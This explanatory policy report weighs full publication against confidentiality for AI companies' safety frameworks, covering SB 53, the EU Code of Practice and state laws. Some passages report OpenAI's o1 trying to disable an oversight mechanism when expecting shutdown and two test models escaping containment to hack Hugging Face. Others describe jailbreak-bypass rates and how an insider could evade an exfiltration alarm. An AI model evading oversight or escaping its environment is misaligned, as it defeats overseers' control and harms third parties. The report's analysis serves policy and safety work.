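# Should AI companies publish their safety frameworks in full or keep parts confidential?

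## What safety frameworks are and what the law lets companies withhold

A safety framework is an AI company's policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its most capable models. It lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, the level of ability that would call for stronger protection, and the steps the company will take at that point. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. California already requires the largest developers to publish such a document, and New York and Illinois will require it from the start of 2027. The law still lets companies withhold parts of the framework and some of the evidence and decisions behind it. Transparency advocates want all of this published. Companies reply that publishing some details would help thieves and attackers or reveal trade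 secrets.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025 and identifies nine recurring elements.

| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
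| Model weight security | How it keeps thieves from the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it stops users from misusing a released model | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it would stop a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When it would stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How it tests hard enough not to underestimate a model | 7 |
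| Evaluation timing | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Who inside or outside the company checks that it follows the policy | 12 |
| Updates | How it revises the policy | 12 |

A typical threshold is OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches when it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The elements that all twelve companies include can be written in fairly general terms. Fewer companies name the conditions under which they would stop.

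People often confuse the framework with two other documents. A system card (or model card) is published with a particular model and describes its tests, capabilities and safeguards. In a periodic risk report, a company applies its framework to its current models and states how large it thinks the risk is. The three documents differ a good deal in how much sensitive detail they contain. The biology threshold in OpenAI's framework contains nothing that would help an attacker. A system card may include test questions or examples of a safeguard failing. In a risk report, the company has to argue that its safeguards hold, which is hard to do convincingly without describing who can access the model weights and what its monitoring misses. A rule that only requires companies to publish the framework therefore doesn't settle the hardest disclosure questions.

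A reader can end up uninformed in four different ways:

- The company redacted the text: "An alarm sounds when outbound traffic passes [redacted]."
- The text was never specific: xAI's framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".
- The company changed the text without notice (a silent change): it drops a promise to pause training, and its summary of the revision mentions only "clarifications".
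- The text came late: a model goes on sale in March and its system card appears in April.

Redaction is the only form of withholding that readers can see. A black bar prompts them to ask what was removed, but they may not notice that a vague sentence leaves something out because it looks complete.

A company that withholds a passage from the public can still show it to a government or to an external reviewer, an outside body that sees non-public material and publishes a judgement on it. Most of the legal rules below concern which information each of these audiences receives.

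### From voluntary pledge to statute

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. The UK government then encouraged other developers to publish their policies before the AI Safety Summit it hosted that November, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a pledge to publish a framework, and four more joined later. Nineteen months after Seoul, METR counted twelve published frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one.

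In the findings that open California's law, the state's legislature credited the major developers with making publication an industry practice, but said it was making reporting mandatory because not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced similar bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to implement and publish frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

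### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), covers "frontier developers", who have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

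A large developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

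Frontier developers must also publish a "transparency report" for each new or substantially modified model by the day of release. A system card can serve as that report. Smaller developers need only give basic information such as the release date and intended uses. Large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The public is therefore entitled to the framework itself but only to summaries of the evidence. When a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

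Companies can largely decide how specific to make their disclosures. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for them. The level of detail was still an open question more than a year after the signing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists it among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

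Section 22757.12(f) allows a company to redact what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, and it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

That is a real constraint, but a limited one. The company must describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so the description of a sufficiently sensitive passage can be nearly empty. The company also decides for itself which redactions are necessary, and the section doesn't require an official to approve them or receive the original. Trade secrets are the permitted ground least related to safety, and Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, warned shortly before the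 signing that developers might use trade secret claims to avoid accountability. The rule also applies only to what a company has written down. A company that never put a figure in its framework has no figure to redact, justify redacting or keep, so the rule, if anything, rewards vagueness.

Companies give some material to the state in confidence. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The legislature exempted both the summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records law, and it required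 the office to limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. From 2027 the office will give the legislature and governor an anonymized, aggregated report on incidents each year.

An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. According to the Assembly committee, the changes that addressed opponents' concerns included having companies file these assessments confidentially, dropping the independent audits that would have been required from 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

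*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR reference for laboratory staff, quotes the penalty clause that remained in the law. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The law excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. For the smallest company in the "large" class, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The liability for breaking one's own framework still matters because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, though it presumably also gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise less.

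### The EU's Code of Practice

California requires companies to publish their safety frameworks but lets them withhold parts, whereas the European Union starts with disclosure to the regulator. The EU's AI Act puts safety duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a voluntary code explains how to meet them. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance another way. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

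*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two documents. The Framework is the company's general policy, and most of it need only be a "high-level description" of processes and measures. The Model Report is closer to a system card and a risk report combined. The company must use it to justify in detail why it considers the model's risk acceptable, describe every security measure it has implemented, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. No American state law described here requires a company to publish anything as revealing as the Model Report.

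The European AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, receives both the Framework and the Model Report. Under Measure 1.4, a signatory gives the Office unredacted access to the Framework, and to each update, within five business days of approving it internally. Under Measure 7.7, the Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. The Office may allow up to 15 more business days if the signatory is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The Office must treat what it receives as confidential.

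Measure 10.2 of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to publish summaries of both documents only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, and the measure doesn't require them to mark or explain what they removed. They don't have to publish any summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already assessed as safe. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) presents the measure as a plain duty to publish the summaries. The text supports the narrower reading by CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre, which regretted how much the clause limits public scrutiny.

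A company that followed only the Code could therefore give the regulator nearly all of its framework without publishing any of it. The largest American developers are also subject to California's law, so the public sees at least the version that law requires them to publish.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, its definitions, obligations and penalties originally differed from those in California's law, but an amendment that became law in March 2026 brought the two into line. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences minor but meaningful. Two of them affect disclosure. Kodama and Chen note that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and that New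 York requires more detail in the framework itself. The requirement for more detail could matter more, because California's redaction rule does not address vague frameworks.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires an independent third party to audit a developer's safety practices (Dunne 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*). The annual audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 alert, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California may follow, since Newsom proposed baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight on 18 November 2026 (Rubio-Licht 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). His proposal would restore something like the audits that legislators had cut from SB 53.

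The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and argues that mandated transparency, which they share, is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three laws let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. A future federal standard could therefore change how developers meet some of these duties. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

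### One security control under both sets of rules

Suppose a company's model weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. The company monitors the data leaving the computers that hold them, and an alarm sounds when any account sends out more than 50 gigabytes in a day. Telling the world that the alarm exists costs the company little and might put off a thief. Publishing the figure would tell a patient insider to copy slightly less than 50 gigabytes a day and finish in about six weeks. (The numbers are invented, but security staff worry about this kind of detail.)

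| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The alarm, if the company chose to mention it; for the figure, either a redaction with a note citing cybersecurity or no sign that anything is missing | Possibly nothing; otherwise a summary that can omit the alarm without a note |
| The regulator | The same published text, with the original in the company's files for five years | The unredacted Framework, plus a Model Report that describes all security measures |
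| An auditor | No right of access; a reviewer whom the company hires sees what the company shows | An outside security reviewer, if the company uses one, can examine the alarm; any available report goes to the AI Office as far as confidentiality allows |

In California, the company can lawfully publish so little because SB 53 requires it to describe only how it "approaches" the security of its weights. "We monitor outbound traffic" would probably be enough. Even the documents the AI Office receives might omit the 50-gigabyte figure, since a description of a measure need not include every setting. But the AI Office can ask the company for more, and the company must keep a record of its measures so that it can answer.

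The two systems differ more sharply if the alarm has stopped working. California could sue the company for breaking its own framework, but the state has no routine way to discover the breach. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects mainly that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Under the EU Code, the company must explain to the AI Office how its measures meet its stated security goal, and an outside security review could contradict that account. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to let an independent auditor examine their safety practices, presumably including whether an alarm like this one still works.

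## The arguments for full publication and for confidentiality

Even advocates of publication rarely ask companies to publish everything. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about the risk information that AI companies keep to themselves. The letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), asks that staff be free to raise concerns publicly "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected", but makes no request about safety frameworks. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, made a similar concession. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes companies publishing their protocols and risk evaluations "in redacted form to protect intellectual property".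 The two sides mostly disagree about how much information each reason for secrecy justifies withholding, and about who should decide.

### The case for publication

Outsiders need to be able to read a company's promises to hold it to them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Because the clause is public, journalists know to ask after any release whether OpenAI has used it.

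Companies can answer that readers need the promise itself but not all the evidence behind it. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why advocates of full publication want the evidence too, and want it on time. Google opened the model to users in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that documentation would follow at general availability. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring them. The Seoul text set no deadline for a model's documentation, but California's law now requires it by the day of release.

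Another argument for publication is based on competition. A company that delays a launch to finish its tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and it can drop a private promise without damaging its reputation. Anthropic used this reasoning when it backed SB 53, saying the law would keep commitments from being "abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Wiener likewise wanted a "level playing field". California still lets a company weaken its framework if it does so openly, so publication makes a retreat more embarrassing but doesn't prevent it.

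Readers can also find mistakes. When OpenAI released its April 2025 framework, ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk "doesn't really say anything", because any level of danger could meet it. It welcomed the new attention to misaligned models used inside the company. Rivals can learn from the technical parts and try the same methods. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company repairs its filters for weapons-related questions after someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Anthropic had a language model generate variations on known jailbreaks and retrained a filter on them. In a test on about 16,000 prompts, split by date, training on the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11 percent to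 0.53 percent.

Companies can share that kind of lesson without publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This helps the members but does little for journalists, academics and civil society groups. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says these groups are often the first to identify harm from a technology.

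The remaining argument for full publication is that companies have a conflict of interest. Hilton and colleagues wrote that companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and know much more than the public about how well their protective measures work. Bommasani and colleagues cite a precedent from the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI companies, which do publish unflattering results. For example, Bommasani and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that its o1 model tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5 percent of tests in which it had been led to expect a shutdown.

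Anthropic's safeguards report is a closer example. The company's policy required protection "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic acknowledged that this could reasonably mean several things and chose a mostly qualitative reading, under which it would put significant obstacles on the most likely paths to a weapon without guarding against every path. That reading may well be sensible, but Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and then decided that it had met it. Outsiders can dispute the interpretation only because Anthropic published it.

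### The case for confidentiality

The public version of that report opens with a notice giving three reasons for redaction: proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". An appendix adds a fourth reason, confidentiality towards third parties. OpenAI reserves a similar right in its April 2025 framework, which says that disclosures about results and safeguards may be "redacted or summarized where necessary". The framework gives intellectual property and safety only as examples, so OpenAI could redact for other reasons. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the clause may not last.

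The strongest of these grounds is the danger of helping attackers. If Anthropic published the exact attack scenarios behind its filters, someone trying to build a weapon would learn which routes experts consider workable and could guess which ones the filters cover less closely. Such facts are information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Outside researchers withhold them too. Anthropic notes that, for this reason, two public biology tests leave out the questions closest to its threat scenarios. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a company that withholds something can still publish it later.

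Bommasani and colleagues reply that companies can describe risks in general terms without weakening security, especially when other models have already shown the same risks. For specific vulnerabilities, they recommend first telling whoever can fix them, then the public. They draw on computer security, where experience counts against relying on secrecy for protection. The analogy works well for a jailbreak, which a company can often patch within days, but badly for a route to a biological weapon, which nobody can patch.

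Anthropic's report shows how much a company can disclose while taking this danger seriously. In a public challenge using earlier filters, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic warned that the filters it deploys are smaller and might be weaker. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and it admitted that its protection is weaker against plots that need only a little help from AI. These details help readers judge the safeguards and seem to offer attackers very little.

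A more important omission concerns another of the policy's requirements, a "compelling case" that Anthropic had identified the important threats. Under that heading, the public version says only, "Details of our threat models are internal only." Readers get evidence that the filters work against the chosen threats, but they can't check whether Anthropic chose the right ones. The information-hazard argument probably justifies this redaction, even though it withholds something an outside critic would badly want to examine.

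Trade secrets are a weaker but real reason for confidentiality. A company may spend heavily to find out which tests and monitoring methods work. If rivals could read the details for free, companies might invest less in safety research. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, who signed the letter after leaving OpenAI, counts as trade secrets only information that would help another organisation copy a system to the company's detriment. Internal discussions, and safety systems that give no competitive advantage, are merely confidential under this definition. Bommasani and colleagues add that publishing what competitors already know does companies almost no harm, and that companies can give the rest to a government that keeps it secure. Under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind similarly aims to inform governments when a model reaches a threshold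 and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public, subject to the company's concerns about proprietary information. Readers of a redacted framework still can't tell whether the missing text describes a valuable method or an embarrassing failure.

Sometimes the law or a contract prevents a company from publishing information. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting, so publishing the results of such work could be a crime. Anthropic's policy required it to document how its safeguards would hold when a partner runs the model on the partner's systems, but in its public report Anthropic says only that this information is "not shared externally for confidentiality reasons". Breaking a confidentiality agreement can be expensive, but the company helped to write the agreement and could have asked the partner to accept a public summary.

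American law also limits what a state can force companies to publish. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is reasonable. A requirement to publish test results is therefore presumably easier to defend in court than a requirement to publish a company's opinion of how large the risk is.

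The last argument for confidentiality is that it protects candour. An internal analysis is most useful when an engineer can write that a safeguard will probably fail. An engineer who expects journalists and opposing lawyers to read the draft may make that warning vaguer or not write it down at all. Governments make much the same argument for keeping officials' advice secret. Anthropic's phrase about preliminary analyses is close to this argument, although it refers to unfinished work and doesn't mention candour.

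Saunders thinks secrecy does more harm to candour than publicity does. He argues that leaders have reason to silence bad news, and that a company is healthier when staff can discuss small problems openly, before a cover-up becomes a bigger scandal than the problems themselves. He imagines a company that encourages employees to post about their safety work every month, "warts and all". Neither he nor Anthropic offers evidence of how staff behave, so this part of the debate rests on intuition. The argument for confidentiality also weakens over time. A draft may deserve protection while people are still arguing over it, but once the company releases the model, the reasoning in the final version explains a decision that affects everyone else. OpenAI accepts this in principle, since it promises to publish its reasons for deploying a major model.

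### What the grounds actually cover

The case for secrecy looks different when applied to one item at a time.

| Item | Ground for withholding it | What companies have published |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Rarely any, unless the wording lists the hard steps in making a weapon | Anthropic and OpenAI print theirs |
| Rule for what happens at the threshold | None of the four | OpenAI says it won't deploy a model above acceptable risk without further measures |
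| Person responsible | Personal safety might protect a name, but hardly a job title | Anthropic and OpenAI give job titles |
| Test results | Information hazard, if a result points to a specific weakness | Anthropic gives success and failure rates |
| Attack scenarios and security settings | Information hazard; sometimes trade secrets | General descriptions |
| Arrangements with partners | Contract | Anthropic withholds them |
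| Drafts and internal disagreement | Candour, until the decision | Final reasoning, at most |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, follows this pattern. It sets out three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It names the offices and officers who may propose changes, from the general counsel to the head of preparedness. It mentions encryption, monitoring and the need for several people to approve access to model weights, but gives no settings. A company that withholds a threshold or a decision rule will therefore struggle to justify it on any of the four grounds. The grounds are stronger for withholding technical detail, but that detail would also give outsiders most of the evidence that a safeguard works.

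### "Trust but verify"

Governor Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked three academic leaders to propose a better approach. Bommasani and colleagues delivered the resulting report in June 2025. Under its motto, "trust but verify", companies would disclose their practices and others would check the claims. For any disclosure, Bommasani and colleagues ask what the information is and who should receive it. They argue that the public should often come first, but that a government agency or a credible outside auditor may be the right audience for some sensitive material.

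They also reject the idea that every gain in openness reduces security. In their view, companies are not yet at the "Pareto frontier", the point past which more of one means less of the other. They present this as a strong belief and don't measure it, but some examples fit. In 2025 they complained that outsiders couldn't tell whether leading developers used basic protections such as access controls and insider-threat detection. OpenAI now says in its 2026 framework that it uses both, and disclosing this hasn't obviously weakened its security. They also want companies to disclose how long outside testers had with a model, who paid them, and what the testers may publish. None of the four grounds for secrecy seems to justify withholding those facts, except perhaps a contract that the company itself drafted.

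Ziosi and others treat SB 53 as a working version of this approach in their November 2026 Carnegie report. California still faces a difficult choice about how much detail to require, because a more detailed framework is easier to check but gives a company more to redact.

So far, the rules rely more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that current obligations consist mainly of disclosures that developers write themselves, and that California's new auditing laws don't require any developer to undergo an audit. The middle position also requires companies to trust that officials can keep secrets, and the public to trust that the verifiers are independent. Staff moves may not help with the public's trust. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and worked on the Carnegie one, has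 since joined Anthropic, and one of the Carnegie report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

### How the companies' positions have moved

OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety, a public objection that had little to do with secrets. The accompanying letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state law by following federal or international frameworks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill before it passed. Winshell (2025) also reported, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, that late amendments narrowed its protection for whistleblowers. The narrower protection directly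 affects the disclosure debate because the signatories of the 2024 letter saw employees as one of the few checks on what companies withhold.

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident although no rule required it to. The following month it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September it endorsed four more California AI bills, including one on independent risk assessment (Nair, 2026). Kimura, a critic, told Fortune (2026) that the extra staff and monitoring could become a "moat" protecting large companies from newer ones. OpenAI itself had warned in 2025 against imposing rules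 meant for large companies on small ones. The changes it requested in August concern which models the law covers and how developers control them, and wouldn't require companies to redact less.

Anthropic's position has been steadier. It has proposed a federal law that would require a public framework and system cards, and a company can support that law while redacting a detailed safeguards report without contradicting itself. However, Anthropic now has two policies. It says that its Frontier Compliance Framework exists to satisfy SB 53 and other rules, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go further. OpenAI has made a similar division. If regulators can enforce only the compliance document, a company could publish its most ambitious promises in full and still face no legal penalty for breaking them.

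### The facts in dispute

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether outsiders can learn enough from the published texts. Companies that favour summaries assume that a careful reader can learn from a summary what would trigger a safeguard, what the company would then do, and roughly how good its evidence is. Critics such as AI Lab Watch say the wording is so loose that almost any conduct would satisfy it. Readers can check who is right, at least about the text, by reading the frameworks closely and comparing successive versions.

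The other uncertainty is whether private review can make up for what the public doesn't see. Saunders suggested an independent body credible enough to announce that it had received serious concerns about a company, even if it couldn't reveal the details. OpenAI began a more ambitious programme in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes bringing in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Such reviewers can partly substitute for public disclosure if they see the important material and remain free to publish unfavourable findings.

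## What outside assessments find in the published frameworks

SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. The assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, which safeguards it applies, and who makes and checks the decisions. A framework can score from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent on each criterion.

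Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. The median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. These scores don't measure how safe the companies are, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. A more useful figure is 54 percent, the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing text on every criterion. Real companies were willing to publish everything in that imaginary framework. However, 16 of the 65 top marks went to companies outside the five leading developers. These companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to act on them.

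SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third in the ranking with 24 percent. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### What companies promise to disclose

Several of the criteria concern transparency, and the three best-known developers differ widely on them.

| Score, in percent | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
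| Sharing evaluation results | 77 | 64 | 43 |
| Telling the public about risks | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| Describing who governs risk | 50 | 75 | 10 |
| Sharing information with peers and governments | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Letting outside evaluators report without interference | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI promises to explain its major deployments and to include the scope and results of its testing. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind doesn't commit to publishing its evaluation results.

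All twelve companies scored zero on the last row because none commits to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Security and trade secrets can't fully explain this, since a company could keep the right to remove dangerous details from an evaluator's report and still promise not to change its conclusions.

### Vague promises

Most of the weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues found are in the frameworks' published text. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Google DeepMind says its arguments that a model is safe "may be updated if deemed necessary". In most frameworks, executives make the final decision regardless of test results, and removing every redaction would not make any of these commitments firmer.

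The frameworks also rarely define failure. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will accept. None sets a measurable standard for its protection against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. This limits what further disclosure could achieve. Anthropic's safeguards report gives the rate at which attacks got past a filter, but readers have no promised figure to compare it with.

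Stelling and colleagues see a case for the loose wording. A company that uses its framework mainly to learn how to manage unfamiliar risks needs room to change its approach, but that flexibility is a defect if outsiders are supposed to hold the company to the text. The researchers conclude that current frameworks are better suited to learning than to accountability. California's law nevertheless relies on them for accountability, and it is hard to prove that a company has broken a commitment that only says what it "may" do.

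Some of the text has become less specific. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". It is hard to see which ground for confidentiality would cover a council's name. Stelling and colleagues add that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weakened promise.

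### Counting silent changes

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, was already recording such edits in its Watchtower, a log of changes to AI companies' policy documents that includes changes the companies didn't announce. According to People of Color in Tech (2025), the group reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had deleted several Biden-era pledges from its Transparency Hub, including a promise to share information across the industry about managing AI risks. The page listed voluntary commitments and was not a safety framework. A log like this documents individual cases but can't show what share of changes companies leave unannounced.

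For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that could be retrieved, along with whatever each company published to explain its revisions. Seven companies had at least two versions, and the study traces 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however weakly. A change is material if it affects the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what happens as a result.

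For each material change, Zhu asks what a person would learn from the company's explanation alone:

- **Announced:** the reader learns that the commitment changed and in which direction. Meta's changelog says that its measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced:** the reader learns which commitment or group of commitments changed, but not how. Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve, and described this as "adjusting the update cadence".
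- **Silent:** the reader learns nothing about it. OpenAI once promised to keep enabling external research and government access. Only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remains, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the difference.

The strict rate counts both partly announced and silent changes as silent. The lenient rate counts only the wholly silent ones.

Google DeepMind moved its safety framework from version 3.0 to version 3.1 in April 2026. Zhu found 27 material changes, of which the company announced 14, partly announced 10 and did not announce 3.

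Strict rate: (10 + 3) / 27 = 48 percent

Lenient rate: 3 / 27 = 11 percent

This was the best result of any revision in the table below. Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven. It fully announced eight of the ten changes that strengthened commitments and none of the six that weakened them.

| Revision | Items in the company's explanation | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
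|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

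The other four pairs belong to xAI, which has no rate because it published no explanation for any of its revisions. Zhu also recalculated the figures by section, since splitting one promise into three can inflate the count. This showed that 49 percent of the changed sections were silent on the strict reading and 20 percent on the lenient one.

### Which changes go unannounced

Zhu found that 75 percent of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That share falls to just under half of all material changes when the 173 new commitments are included. The 75 percent also includes changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment, but excluding these only lowers it to 70 percent.

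Companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, they were silent about 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, at 33 percent against 30, and could easily be chance. So companies usually mentioned the subject of a changed promise, whether it was weakened or strengthened, but they were less likely to say that a promise had become weaker than that one had become stronger. Zhu found the strict gap in seven of the eight revisions, but this is limited evidence because some of the groups are tiny. In Anthropic's version 3.0, for example, the gap is two percentage points and there are only four strengthenings.

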